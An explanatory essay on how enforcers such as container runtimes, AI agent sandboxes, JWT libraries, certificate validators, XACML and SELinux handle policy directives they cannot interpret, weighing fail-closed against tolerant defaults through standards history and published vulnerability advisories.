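# Should AI safety specifications fail closed on directives the enforcer does not understand?

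## What an enforcer can do with a rule it does not understand

A safety specification is a set of rules that people write for a machine to apply. Examples include the settings file of a sandbox, which limits what a program can access on a computer; the list of banned topics behind a content filter; and a system prompt, the standing instructions that an operator (the business or developer who deploys a language model) gives the model before any user arrives. AI developers also publish model specifications, which describe how their models should behave. A single rule in a specification is a directive, and the program or model that applies it is the enforcer. The enforcer will be unable to interpret or carry out some directives. Its designers have to decide beforehand what it should do in those cases, and engineers have given conflicting answers for more than forty years.

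Take a company that runs a coding agent inside a container, a sealed-off part of a Linux machine. The policy for the container is a JSON file in a format that an industry body maintains. The Open Container Initiative's *OCI Runtime Spec v1.3* (2025) lists runc, crun, youki, gVisor and Kata Containers among the programs that implement the format. Somebody at the company writes a file that includes these lines:

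```json
"process": {
    "args": ["python3", "agent.py"],
    "noNewPrivilege": true
},
"root": { "path": "rootfs", "readonly": true }
```

The correct name is `noNewPrivileges`, with a final s. When set to true, it stops the process from gaining additional privileges, so the agent cannot, for instance, start a helper program that runs with administrator rights. The runtime, the program that reads the file and starts the container, has no property with the misspelt name.

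A runtime that ignores the line starts the container and reports nothing. The agent works normally and can gain privileges, although the file appears to forbid this. The effective policy, the set of rules in force, lacks one restriction that is in the written policy. The company may give the agent riskier work because it thinks the restriction holds. False assurance is this mistaken belief together with the extra risk people take because of it.

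A runtime that warns starts the container in the same unprotected state and adds a line to a log. The policy validator in aa-gateway, whose policy files cover tools, budgets and network access, works in a similar way. It returns the finished policy with a list of non-fatal warnings, including any about unknown keys. These warnings help only if somebody reads them. APNIC's *Lessons learned from the robustness principle* (2019) recommends logging every error, however trivial, but distinguishes recording an error from paying attention to it.

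A runtime can reject the file and refuse to proceed. The author gets an error, adds the missing s, and a minute later the agent is running under the intended policy. The *Policy reference* for oidc-ssh-ca, a service that controls SSH logins, specifies that a key the current version does not support is a parse error. Rejection causes little disruption when the author is at the keyboard, but it causes more when the container restarts at three in the morning and nobody may be there to fix the file.

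Version 1.2.1 of the specification, which Debian distributes, already settles the choice for this format: "Runtimes MAY log unknown properties but MUST otherwise ignore them", and the next sentence rules out errors. In *silently ignore incorrect keywords in config.json*, Cai (2017) reported to Red Hat that runc consistently accepted `rootPropagation` where the real name is `rootfsPropagation`. Four weeks later Cai closed the report as not an issue with runc and asked for a fix in a separate set of checking tools, which was correct under the text Debian distributes. Red Hat's *Silently dropped wrong/extra fields in YAML syntax check in RHACM* describes the same problem in Kubernetes, which manages containers across many machines. A typo in a policy is dropped without an error, and the policy then behaves in ways its author did not expect.

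### Four situations that look alike

The misspelt line is an unrecognised directive, one whose name, value or meaning the enforcer cannot interpret. Typing mistakes are a common cause. Another is version skew, where the author wrote a valid rule for one version of the enforcer but a different version reads it. An old runtime cannot tell whether `noNewPrivilege` is a typing mistake or a feature added in a later version.

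A misspelled value can be treated differently from a misspelled name. The container format lets an author block individual system calls, the requests a program makes to the operating system, by attaching the action `SCMP_ACT_ERRNO` to them. If the author writes `SCMP_ACT_ERNO` instead, the runtime must stop with an error, because the specification requires one for any invalid or unsupported value. A misspelled name doesn't stop the container, even though both mistakes lose a restriction the author wanted. The format allows unknown names because it grows by adding new ones.

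Some directives are unenforceable because the enforcer can read them but has no means of carrying them out. NVIDIA's *Policy Schema Reference* documents OpenShell, a sandbox for AI agents that uses Landlock, a Linux kernel feature, to confine an agent to listed directories. The kernel may lack Landlock even when the policy has no errors, and the policy writer chooses what happens then. Under the default setting, `best_effort`, OpenShell warns and continues without Landlock, while `hard_requirement` makes it abort. Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code has a similar setting, `sandbox.failIfUnavailable`, which makes a missing sandbox a hard failure.

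In the remaining case, no rule is faulty, but the agent attempts something the policy does not cover, such as reading an unlisted directory. Default deny settles this case, as in OpenShell, which makes every unlisted path inaccessible. Default deny does not solve the whole problem, because it only decides what happens to actions outside the policy. If the enforcer cannot read a line inside the policy, the outcome depends on what that line was for.

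### Grants, restrictions and duties

A grant permits an action, a restriction forbids one, and a duty requires one, such as logging. One of NVIDIA's example policies gives an agent read-write access to GitHub's API, then uses the key `deny_rules` to block it from submitting reviews on pull requests, changing branch protection and accessing a repository's rulesets. The agent can therefore propose code but cannot approve it or remove the checks on it.

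Suppose an enforcer drops one part of this policy. If it drops the grant, default deny blocks the agent from reaching GitHub, and somebody probably notices within the hour. If it drops `deny_rules`, the agent has read-write access with no exceptions. Default deny doesn't block the forbidden review, because the broad grant already covers it. OpenShell policies can also contain duties, such as a filter that strips API tokens out of outgoing requests. If the enforcer drops that filter, the requests still go out with the tokens in them.

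Let *G* be the set of actions that the grants cover and *R* the set that the restrictions cover. Restrictions take precedence, so the agent may do whatever is in *G* but not in *R*. Losing a grant either shrinks the set of allowed actions or leaves it unchanged, while losing a restriction either enlarges it or leaves it unchanged. Losing a duty does not change the set, but whatever the duty required alongside those actions does not happen.

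To fail closed is to fall back to a more restrictive state when something goes wrong, and to fail open is to fall back to a more permissive one. Ignoring a rule can do either, since the same code that ignores unknown names fails closed when it ignores a grant and fails open when it ignores a restriction. A system can also fail closed without stopping. When OpenShell loads a policy from disk and the policy fails validation, it falls back to a restrictive default.

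The effect of ignoring part of a rule depends on which part is ignored, whatever heading it appears under. One of OpenShell's allow rules permits a request only if its `service` query parameter begins with `git-`. An enforcer that kept the rule but skipped an unfamiliar `query` key would widen the grant. In oidc-ssh-ca, a rule with `enabled: false` stays in the file but has no effect. An enforcer that skipped the `enabled` key would reactivate a grant that somebody had switched off.

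In OpenShell's `best_effort` mode, if one listed directory is missing, the sandbox skips it and applies the rest, so the agent has one fewer grant. If every listed directory is inaccessible, applying the resulting empty list would block all file access. OpenShell instead issues a warning and continues without Landlock, leaving only ordinary file permissions. Each lost grant therefore tightens the sandbox until the last one is lost, which removes the Landlock restrictions entirely.

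Duties have gaps that are harder to spot. OpenShell's filters have a setting, `on_error`, whose default value, `fail_closed`, blocks a request when the filter breaks. But the setting only applies to filters that OpenShell has selected for that kind of traffic. A filter built for ordinary web requests does not run on WebSocket messages, which travel over a connection that stays open, so OpenShell lets the messages through and records the gap, whatever the value of `on_error`. NVIDIA chose the opposite in a similar case. When a policy's author tells the sandbox to skip its handling of encrypted connections at an endpoint, OpenShell cannot inspect that traffic, so it rejects the whole policy if a fail-closed filter could cover the endpoint.

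This would answer much of the question if the enforcer could identify the kind of rule it had failed to read, but often it cannot. Anyone who reads English can see that `noNewPrivilege` is meant to restrict something, but a JSON parser treats it like any other string. The rule's author can supply the missing information with a must-understand marker, a label that tells the enforcer to refuse if it cannot process the rule. Without one, designers need a single default for every unknown name, and two old engineering traditions favor different defaults.

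### Fail-safe defaults and the robustness principle

*The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) sets out eight principles for designing protection mechanisms. One of them, which Saltzer and Schroeder trace to E. Glaser in 1965, is fail-safe defaults: "Base access decisions on permission rather than exclusion." They argue that a faulty mechanism for giving permission tends to refuse access, which is safe and quickly detected. A faulty mechanism for excluding people tends to let them in, which can go unnoticed because normal use does not usually include attempts at unauthorized access. A misspelt restriction is a faulty exclusion of this kind.

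Strictly, the principle covers only actions that no rule mentions, but its reasoning also supports writing policies as lists of grants where possible and being suspicious of any restriction that might fail silently. Saltzer and Schroeder also discuss an approach similar to warning, in which mechanisms reliably record a breach instead of preventing it. They write that computer systems rarely use this approach because it is difficult to guarantee discovery once security is broken. A warning at startup is better placed because it arrives before any harm, but someone still has to read it. Saltzer and Schroeder did not present any of their eight principles as absolute; they treated a violation as a symptom of potential trouble and a reason to review the design.

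The other tradition comes from Internet protocols, the agreed formats in which computers exchange messages. *The Robustness Principle Reconsidered* dates Jon Postel's formulation of the robustness principle to 1981 and says its purpose was to get different implementations of network services to work together. Thomson and Schinazi (2023), in *Maintaining Robust Protocols*, find an earlier form in a January 1980 specification, just after a sentence acknowledging that readers may interpret the text differently. The best-known wording is "Be liberal in what you accept, and conservative in what you send". *Robustness Principle*, in Connected: Internet Encyclopedia, reproduces it from RFC 1122 (RFCs are the numbered documents of the Internet's standards process). In the accompanying example, a protocol defines four error codes, and software that receives a fifth may log it but must not fail. The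 container format's clause on unknown properties sets out almost the same rule.

The two principles conflict less than they seem to. A fifth error code is information from another machine, and a receiver that skips it loses only a little. A line in a policy is an instruction from someone who is counting on the receiver to carry it out. *Long-Term Viability of Protocol Extension Mechanisms* (Thomson and Pauly, 2021) recognises this difference. It leaves deliberate blocking out of its argument for keeping protocols open to change, and notes that functions that seek to make security guarantees, such as firewalls, are especially likely to prohibit unknown capabilities.

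### The case against silent tolerance

In *Maintaining Robust Protocols* (RFC 9413), Thomson and Schinazi reconsider Postel's rule on behalf of the Internet Architecture Board. They divide robustness into resilience against software defects, resilience against attacks, and tolerance of input that the specification did not prepare the software for. They do not object to the first two, but they write that tolerating unexpected input is "no longer considered best practice in all scenarios".

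Their main reason is that tolerated errors become entrenched. When receivers accept a slightly wrong message, the sender's developers don't learn of the mistake. Other developers accommodate it, and soon every new program has to do the same. In TLS, the protocol that encrypts web traffic, some servers used to cut the connection if the client's opening message ended with an empty extension. This was a bug in the servers, but so many had it that client developers had to arrange their messages to avoid it. Thomson and Schinazi see two stable states. If most existing software is strict, faulty new programs fail at once and their developers fix them, but if most of it is lenient, faulty programs survive and later ones must be lenient in the same ways.

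The same could plausibly happen with policy files. An author whose misspelt restriction causes no trouble has no reason to recheck it and may well copy the file into the next project. If the enforcer later starts rejecting unknown names, both copies will stop working.

Skipping unknown elements is not always a fault. Thomson and Schinazi distinguish tolerance from planned extensibility, in which a specification defines in advance how receivers must handle new elements, so that a new element is no longer unexpected. Planned extensibility has worked well for email and web headers. Software generally ignores headers it does not need or understand, and Thomson and Pauly find no significant barrier to introducing new ones. They add that such mechanisms stay reliable only through regular use. Some protocols send meaningless reserved values, a practice called greasing, to expose software that breaks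 on unfamiliar input.

But planning is not enough when the new element is a safeguard or changes the meaning of its neighbours. The container format's specification has a clear clause, under the heading "Extensibility", telling runtimes to ignore fields they do not know. *config*, Sarai's proposed change to that specification, describes what happened after it gained fields for remapping user identities on a mounted directory: older runtimes ignored the fields and configured the mounts incorrectly. Sarai proposed adding new mount options that older runtimes would reject, in effect a must-understand marker after the fact. Testing showed that runc raised an error for regular mounts, but not for bind mounts, which attach an existing directory at a second location. Sarai called the original extensibility plan "a bit misguided" and predicted that it would cause a security issue. A contributor who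 agreed had already written a patch to make runc fail on unknown fields, but had never submitted it because of the clause. Another participant took a milder view, that runtimes have supported most fields for years and few cases do real damage. Even so, ignoring unknown elements under a clear rule is predictable, but it is safe only when the receiver can do without them.

Thomson and Schinazi recommend "virtuous intolerance", which means raising a fatal error in conditions that the specification does not cover, so that faults get attention, and reporting the error to whoever made the mistake. This works if strict software is common enough for newcomers to run into it, and if the specification supports the strictness.

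Failing closed can also reject too much. BGP, the protocol by which networks tell each other about routes, once required a router to reset its whole session with a neighbour over one invalid update. Few implementers complied. Many routers instead treated the affected route as withdrawn, and a later standard set precise rules based on that practice. A similar problem arose in kanade, which sends jobs to client programs on a fleet of machines. During gradual upgrades, a single new field made older clients reject the entire job. The developers made the clients tolerate unknown fields and put the strict check at the point where somebody submits the job, with an error that lists every offending key. That check is close to ideal for catching typing mistakes, but it does not stop an old client from dropping a correctly spelt restriction that the client does not recognise.

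The advice in RFC 9413 also applies only where people can update the software. Thomson and Schinazi say that it does not cover deployments whose lifecycles make updates rare or impossible. Even with that limit, the Board's approval was broad but not unanimous, because people in the standards community had concerns about how widely the advice holds. For a safety specification, whether the condition is met depends on who can repair what. A developer who controls both the policy file and the sandbox can fix either in minutes. An operator who writes a system prompt for another company's model can reword an instruction but cannot upgrade the model. If the model refuses to proceed because it has no means of carrying out a rule, the operator must delete the rule or change models.

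## Rules marked as mandatory in tokens, certificates and access decisions

A must-understand marker lets a rule's author decide whether enforcers that do not understand the rule may skip it. Enforcers can still skip unmarked rules, so new rules can be added to the format. Signed web tokens, the certificates behind secure websites and the access-control language XACML all use this design. Their histories show how well the design works when many authors and enforcers have to cooperate.

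### The "crit" header

When a user logs in, a web service often issues a signed token, a short piece of text that the user's software presents with each later request. *JSON Web Signature (JWS)* (Jones, 2015), also known as RFC 7515, defines the usual format. In its compact form, a token has a header, a payload and a signature. The payload might hold the user's name and role. The header holds parameters the recipient needs to check the token, such as `alg`, the signing algorithm. The signature covers both parts, so nobody without the key can alter them undetected.

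Developers may invent new header parameters. By default, a recipient must ignore any it does not understand, as a draft of the standard by Jones states outright. The `crit` parameter overrides this default. It is a list of the header parameters that the recipient has to understand, and the standard illustrates it with a hypothetical expiry time:

```json
{"alg": "ES256", "crit": ["exp"], "exp": 1363284000}
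```

The recipient decodes this header, finds `exp` on the list and checks whether it can process that parameter and its value. If it can, it applies the expiry time and verifies the signature. If it can't, the token is invalid, even if the signature is valid. Without `crit`, an older recipient that doesn't support `exp` would ignore it and keep accepting the token after it expired.

The standard also allows `crit` only in the signed header. Some tokens carry a second, unsigned header, and anyone who handles the token in transit could delete `crit` from there. The `crit` list may not be empty or name a parameter that is missing from the token.

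Authors need not use `crit`, but every implementation must understand and process it. The design depends on that requirement because `crit` is itself a header parameter. A library without code for `crit` skips it like any other unknown parameter, and every rule it lists loses its protection.

### Libraries that never read the marker

Two Python libraries had exactly this fault. OSV's *GHSA-752w-5fwx-jx9f* (2026), an entry in a database of open-source vulnerabilities, demonstrates it in PyJWT with the following header:

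```json
{
  "alg": "HS256",
  "crit": ["x-custom-policy"],
  "x-custom-policy": "require-mfa"
}
```

MFA (multi-factor authentication) requires a second proof of identity besides the password. PyJWT has no code for `x-custom-policy`, so it should have refused the token, but it returned the payload, with `attacker` as the user and `admin` as the role. Another Python library, jwcrypto, rejected the same token with an error about the unknown critical header. PyJWT's developers fixed the vulnerability, CVE-2026-32597, in version 2.12.0.

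The fault in Authlib, CVE-2025-59420, became public six months earlier. OSV's *GHSA-9ggr-2464-2j32* (2025) describes a test with two tokens. One listed a made-up parameter, `bork`, as critical. The other listed `cnf`, which ties a token to a cryptographic key held by the user, so a thief who copies the token cannot use it without the key. The Java library Nimbus and the JavaScript library jose rejected both tokens, while Authlib 1.6.3 accepted both. Version 1.6.4 fixes the fault.

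GitLab's *CVE-2026-35042* (2026) records the same fault in fast-jwt, a JavaScript library. Boggan's *python-jose* tested four libraries with a token containing an unknown critical header, `foobar`, and found two more that accept it. The table combines these results with those from the Authlib and PyJWT advisories.

| Library and version | Token with an unknown critical header |
|---|---|
| Nimbus 9.37.x | Rejects |
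| jose 5 | Rejects |
| jwcrypto | Rejects |
| PyJWT 2.12.0 | Rejects |
| PyJWT 2.8.0 | Accepts |
| Authlib 1.6.3 | Accepts |
| python-jose 3.3.0 | Accepts |
| jsonwebtoken 9.0.2 | Accepts |

RFC 7515 dates from May 2015, so PyJWT ignored the requirement for almost eleven years. Ubuntu's *CVE-2026-32597* (2026) lists package fixes as far back as the 16.04 release. Few people had reason to notice, because a library that skips `crit` handles every ordinary token correctly and fails only when someone sends a token it should refuse. For libjwt, dafanasiev (2021), in *[FeatureReq] add support for crit header parameter* asked for the missing check, and the request was still open in January 2025.

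### What an attacker would need

Both demonstrations need the signing key. Their tokens use HS256, an algorithm in which a single secret both creates and checks signatures. The PyJWT example signs its token with the word `secret`, and the Authlib advisory prints the 32-byte secret it uses. An attacker with a service's real key would not need either flaw, because they could sign a token that makes them an administrator and leave out `crit`, and even the strictest library in the table would accept it. In the PyJWT example, the `admin` role comes from having the key, and the flaw only removes the requirement for a second factor.

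An attacker who has a genuine token but not the key can exploit the flaw. Suppose a login service issues a token after checking only a password, and marks `require-mfa` as critical so that other services will ask for a second factor. A thief with a stolen password can get this token, and a service running an old version of PyJWT will let the thief in without a second factor. In the `cnf` case, the thief copies a token from the user's machine and replays it from another.

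Both advisories also warn that when a company mixes libraries, a gateway may reject a token that a service behind it accepts. To exploit this, an attacker would still need a way to reach the service without going through the gateway. The tests overstate how useful the strict libraries would be in practice. Nimbus and jose rejected the `cnf` token because they did not support the header either, so they would have rejected it from its rightful owner too. In a working system, someone has to add support for the header to the gateway and remember to add it to every service behind it.

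Both vulnerabilities score 7.5 out of 10 on CVSS, the usual severity scale. Red Hat's *CVE-2025-59420* bases the Authlib score on a network attack with low complexity, no privileges required and a high impact on integrity, and the PyJWT score has the same components. A score of 7.5 is reasonable for a service that relies on `crit` to control access but looks too high for any other, and neither advisory names a deployed service that relied on `crit`. Exploit Intel's page *CVE-2026-32597* lists only a proof of concept for PyJWT and estimates the probability of exploitation at 0.0001.

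Upgrading to a library that reads `crit` is not enough, because the library relies on the developer to list the headers the application can handle. In jose, adding a name to the list of recognised headers makes the error go away (*types.CritOption.md*). The library won't check that the header is present or process it, so the application has to do both. Nimbus also lets its users leave a critical header to the application (Dzhuvinov, 2015, *Interface CriticalHeaderParamsAware*). A developer whose logins have started failing could add `x-custom-policy` to the list, see the errors stop and never write the code that asks for a second factor.

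### Critical extensions in certificates

A certificate is a signed statement that a public key belongs to a particular website, person or organisation. A certificate authority (CA) signs it. Browsers trust a limited set of CAs, which can delegate signing to subordinate CAs. *PKIX Certificate and CRL Profile* (Cooper, 2008), published as RFC 5280, defines the Internet's version of the X.509 certificate format. Additional information goes into extensions, each with an identifier, a value and a true-or-false flag named `critical`, which is false by default.

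Software must reject a certificate if it does not recognise an extension marked critical or cannot process that extension's contents. It may skip an unrecognised extension that is not marked critical, but it must process every extension it recognises, whether or not it is marked. The critical flag is inside each extension, so programmers will see it when they write code to read extensions. That probably makes it harder to overlook than `crit`, which is a separate entry that most tokens lack.

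RFC 5280 lets issuers choose only some of the markings. Certificate authorities must mark some restrictions as critical, and must not mark as critical the authority key identifier, which helps software find the right key. The standard also lists extensions that all conforming software must recognise. If all software followed that list, marking a listed extension as critical would not cause any software to reject a certificate for failing to recognise it.

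One extension on the list is name constraints, which confines a subordinate CA to certain names, such as those under bobswidgets.com. *X.509 Name Constraints and FreeIPA* (Tweedale, 2019) points out that nothing prevents the constrained CA from issuing a certificate outside its limits. The client has to check, and one that doesn't would accept a certificate for google.com from a CA limited to bobswidgets.com. If the constraint is marked critical, a client that does not recognise it must reject the constrained CA's own certificate, and so cannot trust anything issued under it.

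RFC 5280 softens this drastic response for software that recognises name constraints but can process only some types of name. The software must reject a later certificate only if it contains a name of a constrained type that the software cannot process. For example, an unsupported constraint on email addresses need not block a website's certificate that contains no email address. The same approach could work for other policies wherever the enforcer can tell which requests an unsupported rule would affect.

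### Why issuers left the flag off

In 2012 Apple's software did not support name constraints, a certificate extension. The US government's Federal PKI, a network of certificate authorities that vouch for one another, marked the extension as critical, so Apple's software rejected the certificates, which is the correct response to a critical extension that software does not recognize. *PKI Certificate "Name Constraints" extension treated as an unknown critical extension* (Disiena, 2012) reproduces an exchange in which Timothy Miller called the problem Apple's bug, since the standard requires support for name constraints. Miller wrote that the constraints were there for important security reasons and that the Federal PKI would not relax them to suit a faulty implementation.

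The rejection was correct, but people still had to get their work done. Miller's workaround was for users to trust the relevant authority directly and avoid the paths through the constrained certificates. Miller acknowledged that this added a risk of name collisions, which the constraints existed to prevent.

The CA/Browser Forum, a voluntary body of certificate authorities (CAs) and browser makers, made the opposite choice a week later. Its *Ballot 75* (2012) changed the requirement so that CAs should mark name constraints as critical but could leave them unmarked until widely used software supported them. *BRs*, a later discussion of the Forum's Baseline Requirements, explains that the Forum allowed this because Apple's software and a version of OpenSSL still in support could not process the extension. Leaving it unmarked exposed users of that software to risk, but *BRs* describes this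 as an acceptable trade-off at the time, because CAs could constrain more of their subordinates and most clients would enforce the limits.

The trade-off makes sense when an issuer compares the choices for old and new clients:

| Issuer's choice | Client that supports name constraints | Client that does not |
|---|---|---|
| Critical constraint | Enforces it | Rejects the certificate |
| Unmarked constraint | Enforces it | Ignores it |
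| No constraint | Has nothing to enforce | Has nothing to enforce |

An unmarked constraint protects users of newer clients and leaves users of older ones no worse off than having no constraint. It also suits the issuer. When a critical constraint shuts out Apple users, the issuer or its customer gets complaints the same day. An old client's failure to enforce an unmarked constraint harms no one until somebody misuses the subordinate CA, and the harm then falls on whoever trusted the false certificate.

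The exception allowing non-critical name constraints was meant to be temporary. Sleevi (2019) proposed ending it in *Removing the exception to allow non-critical name constraints*. Sleevi (2020), in *Critical Name Constraints*, quotes a message from Apple's Clint Wilson that gives iOS 9.0 and macOS 10.12 as the first versions to support critical name constraints. Fuentes (2020), in *Question on BR 3.2.2.6*, was still asking whether Apple had solved its support problem. The certificate authority HARICA, in the discussion *Critical Name Constraints*, reported that some open-source tools would break if the extension were critical. In July 2025, thirteen years after the ballot, the Baseline Requirements text in *CA Certificate Name Constraints* still allowed CAs to avoid marking the extension critical to accommodate legacy applications.

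The exception was a sensible compromise, but it also removes pressure on developers to fix their software. A participant in the *BRs* discussion found no trouble with critical constraints in Java, .NET, Node.js or Python, but did find a problem in Go. Years earlier, vanbroup (2016) had complained that Go did not handle constraints on directory names, although RFC 5280 requires it. Another participant guessed that most of the people the gap would affect were using unmarked constraints or none, and so never saw the error. This participant feared that making the flag compulsory might put CAs off name constraints altogether, but thought it might also persuade Go's developers to fix the problem. Thomson and Schinazi describe the same entrenchment in network protocols.

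Marking everything as critical is the opposite mistake. The word "critical" encourages it because it sounds like a measure of importance, but the flag determines what happens when software doesn't understand the rule. If an issuer marks a harmless hint as critical, older clients will refuse a certificate they could have used safely. Cooper warns that marking extensions outside the standard as critical may inhibit interoperability, and RFC 7515 forbids listing the standard's own parameters in `crit`. Frequent pointless refusals would also give developers a reason to declare headers as recognised just to silence the error. In the name constraints dispute, however, the pressure was to mark too little, because the issuer's customers notice refusals.

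### Obligations and advice in XACML

XACML extends the idea to duties, which are instructions that a policy can attach to an access decision. One program, the policy decision point, reads the policy and answers a request with a decision such as Permit or Deny. Another, the policy enforcement point, guards the resource and applies the decision. For example, a hospital's policy might permit a doctor to open a patient's record and also require an entry in an audit log.

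OASIS's *eXtensible Access Control Markup Language (XACML) Version 3.0 Plus Errata 01* (2017) divides the instructions that accompany an access decision into obligations and advice. The enforcement point may safely ignore advice. If a Permit comes with obligations, the basic kind of enforcement point may allow access only if it "understands and it can and will discharge those obligations". It must therefore refuse access if it cannot interpret an obligation, has no means of carrying it out, or will not carry it out. For example, a program that can interpret an obligation to record the access in an audit log, but has nowhere to write the record, must refuse access.

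XACML 3.0 defines no obligations of its own, so the policy's author and the enforcement point's developer have to agree beforehand on what each one means. OASIS's 2024 draft, *eXtensible Access Control Markup Language Version 4.0*, uses one element for both obligations and advice and distinguishes them with an attribute called `IsObligation`. The policy's author then sets a single flag to choose whether a rule is mandatory, as in a certificate.

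Obligations on a refusal cause more trouble. Suppose the policy denies a request and requires the enforcement point to alert security staff, but the enforcement point cannot send alerts. According to OASIS, it shall deny access only if it can discharge the obligation. The outcome then depends on which of the standard's three kinds of enforcement point the developer chose. The table follows the literal wording and includes Indeterminate, the decision that results when a policy uses an optional feature the decision point does not support.

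| Enforcement point | Permit with an obligation it cannot discharge | Deny with an obligation it cannot discharge | Indeterminate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | Does not permit | Outcome unclear | Undefined |
| Deny-biased | Denies | Denies | Denies |
| Permit-biased | Permits | Permits | Permits |

In a permit-biased system, adding a duty to a restriction can therefore cancel the restriction, so the visitor gets in because the alarm is broken. The standard's background section requires conforming enforcement points to deny access unless they can discharge every obligation, but that section is not binding. A sounder rule would be to keep the refusal in force and report the missing alert. When the decision is Permit, a permit-biased system also lets the doctor open the record without leaving a trace in the log. A must-understand marker works only if the refusal it triggers leads to the safer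 state, which for a Deny means refusing the request even when the attached duty fails.

An obligation can also be lost before it reaches the enforcement point. The decision point returns obligations only from rules that it evaluated and whose result matches the final decision. If two rules would each permit the doctor's request and only one requires logging, the decision point might evaluate only the other rule and never return the logging obligation. Where such variation is unacceptable, OASIS recommends a method that evaluates rules in a fixed order.

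The decision point does not learn what the enforcement point did with its answer. In 2012 Andrea Margheri, a student at the University of Florence, asked on an XACML mailing list what should happen when an enforcement point cannot carry out an obligation. One reply, in *XACML 3.0 Obligations* (2012), said that the enforcement point acts as if the decision had been Deny, although the decision remains a Permit with obligations. The decision point cannot know that the enforcement point was unable to comply. Another reply in *XACML 3.0 Obligations* countered that an enforcement point cannot make sure that the decision point applies the right policies either. An auditor therefore cannot tell from the decision point's records alone whether the enforcement point logged the doctor's access, refused it, or allowed it without logging.

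## Operating system, browser and cluster policies under version skew

A must-understand marker helps when an enforcer encounters a rule it cannot interpret. Version skew can also leave an enforcer with no applicable rule, when the enforcer is newer than the policy and controls actions the policy's author did not know about. This is routine in operating systems, because different groups write the kernel and the security policy, and administrators update the two at different times.

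SELinux, a security module in the Linux kernel, labels every process and file and denies any access that the loaded policy does not allow. The policy sorts objects into classes, such as files, directories and sockets, and defines permissions for each class, such as `read`, `open` and `lock`. The kernel checks its own list of classes and permissions. Vermeulen (2020), in *SELinux System Administration, Third Edition*, uses `block_suspend` as an example, a permission that lets a process stop the machine from going to sleep. If the kernel checks `block_suspend` but the policy predates it, the policy has no rule for or against it.

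Let *K* be the set of permissions the kernel checks and *P* the set the policy defines. The gap is *U* = *K* \ *P*, the permissions that the kernel checks and the policy does not define. If *A* is what the policy's rules allow one process to do to one object, SELinux has three ways to handle *U*:

| Setting | Does the policy load? | What the process may do |
|---|---|---|
| `deny` | Yes | *A* |
| `reject` | Only if *U* is empty | *A* |
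| `allow` | Yes | *A* ∪ *U* |

*U* is the same for every process, so under `allow` a tightly confined web server gets the same undefined permissions as an administrator's shell. Linux's ordinary file permissions and privilege checks still apply, so `allow` removes only SELinux's additional check on those permissions.

### Why SELinux lets the policy choose

Before 2007 SELinux denied everything in *U*. When somebody updated the kernel without updating the policy, every operation that needed a new permission failed (Paris 2007, *SELinux*, a bug report to Fedora). This could break working programs, because a new check often covers something programs already do. For example, later kernels added `watch` permissions, which a program needs in order to be notified when a file changes. If SELinux still denied everything in *U*, updating the kernel but not the policy would stop those notifications.

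Paris, a Red Hat engineer, had already proposed allowing permissions that a policy does not define. In the discussion of *Ability to allow undefined permissions and classes -v2* (Paris, 2007), another developer, Joshua Brindle, objected that SELinux denies by default, so it should deny access when it does not know a class. Brindle was thinking of programs outside the kernel that define their own classes and can consult the kernel about them. If the kernel's policy lacked those classes, the new option would allow everything in them. Paris answered that the point was to let a policy's author make the rule "a little less rigid", but accepted the concern about outside programs. The next version, *Ability to allow undefined permissions and classes -v3* (Paris, 2007), applied the permissive treatment only to classes that the kernel defines.

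Stephen Smalley of the US National Security Agency wanted some mismatches between the kernel and the SELinux policy to remain fatal. SELinux stores each permission as a position in a row of bits, and related classes inherit their first positions from a common definition. If the kernel and the policy disagree about that definition, the later positions shift, and a rule meant to grant one permission could grant another. Smalley thought this change was too substantive for a running kernel to adapt to. An enforcer can work around a missing name, but it cannot safely apply rules whose meaning has changed.

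Smalley also asked for three settings instead of an on/off switch, so that a policy's author could choose to stop the policy from loading. A week later, Paris (2007) implemented all three in *Ability to allow unknown class and permissions -v4*. Paris gave `deny` the value zero because the relevant flags in existing policy files were already zero, so old policies behaved as before on a new kernel. Paris's final patch (2007), also titled *SELinux*, kept `deny` as the default and let other programs read the setting through two files.

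The developers then disagreed about who should be able to change the setting, in an exchange that continues in *Where to specific the handling of unknown kernel classes and perms* (Brindle, 2007). Smalley preferred to set it when building the policy, so that anyone could learn the kernel's behaviour by inspecting the policy. Brindle wanted administrators to be able to override it in a local configuration file, `semanage.conf`, without a rebuild. Smalley objected that nobody audits changes to that file, so it would be hard to tell which behaviour had been in force at a given time. Brindle agreed to leave local changes for later and said that the system should be able to audit the setting. By 2020, according to Vermeulen, administrators could set it in `semanage.conf`.

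Vermeulen describes `reject` as halting the system when the kernel checks an unknown permission, whereas Paris's patch describes it as refusing to load the policy. A running machine that refuses a new policy keeps the old one, and little happens. At boot there is no old policy to keep, and a machine set to enforce SELinux normally stops, so the two descriptions can amount to the same thing. An administrator who chooses `reject` therefore needs to test a new kernel with the existing policy before restarting, or risk losing access to the machine.

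### What distributions choose

The kernel's default is `deny`, but many Linux users get `allow`. AlmaLinux sets `allow` when it builds its targeted policy, which confines selected programs and is the default on new installations. It sets `deny` for its multi-level security (MLS) policy, which keeps data at different levels of sensitivity apart. openSUSE does the same. Gentoo's *Always use the unknown permissions handling build option* (2014) made `deny` the explicit default for its hardened policy. This pattern makes sense because people who install an MLS policy have presumably accepted some broken programs in return for strict control, unlike most people who install a general-purpose system.

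Chepkov (2013) gives an example of `allow`. Vadym Chepkov's hosting provider required a 3.x kernel, but the security policy came from CentOS 6, whose kernel was version 2.6.32. At startup the log listed 17 permissions missing from the policy and reported that the kernel would allow them. Chepkov asked whether SELinux was broken. Dominick Grift replied that it was only an incompatibility between versions and that Chepkov could ignore the messages. By Grift's account, only `wake_alarm`, `block_suspend`, `syslog` and `attach_queue` mattered at all. A kernel that matched the policy would also have allowed what those four control.

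That last point is the best argument for `allow`. The old kernel never checked `block_suspend`, so a new kernel that checks it and always grants it leaves the machine no less protected than before. But the argument fails if the new permission replaces part of an old one. For example, `syslog` covers privileged operations on the kernel's log, which Linux developers split off from a much broader permission, `sys_admin`. An old policy might withhold `sys_admin` from a process partly to block those operations. The policy predates `syslog` and cannot withhold it, so under `allow` that restriction is lost. SELinux separately checks access to the log, which limits the damage here, but a policy's author cannot count on there always being a second check. The argument is also weaker for permissions that guard a new kernel feature, because the old kernel had no such feature to misuse.

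The log messages had improved by the time Chepkov saw them. In December 2007 Daniel Walsh, who also worked on SELinux, posted the line `policy loaded with handle_unknown=allow` to the mailing list with the comment "Have no idea what this means." Paris (2007), in *Rawhide kernel is reporting*, explained the line and suggested printing a clearer message, and only when a permission was missing. The 2013 log listed every missing permission and how the kernel would handle it. Chepkov understood the message well enough to be uneasy, but could not judge which of the 17 entries mattered without expert help.

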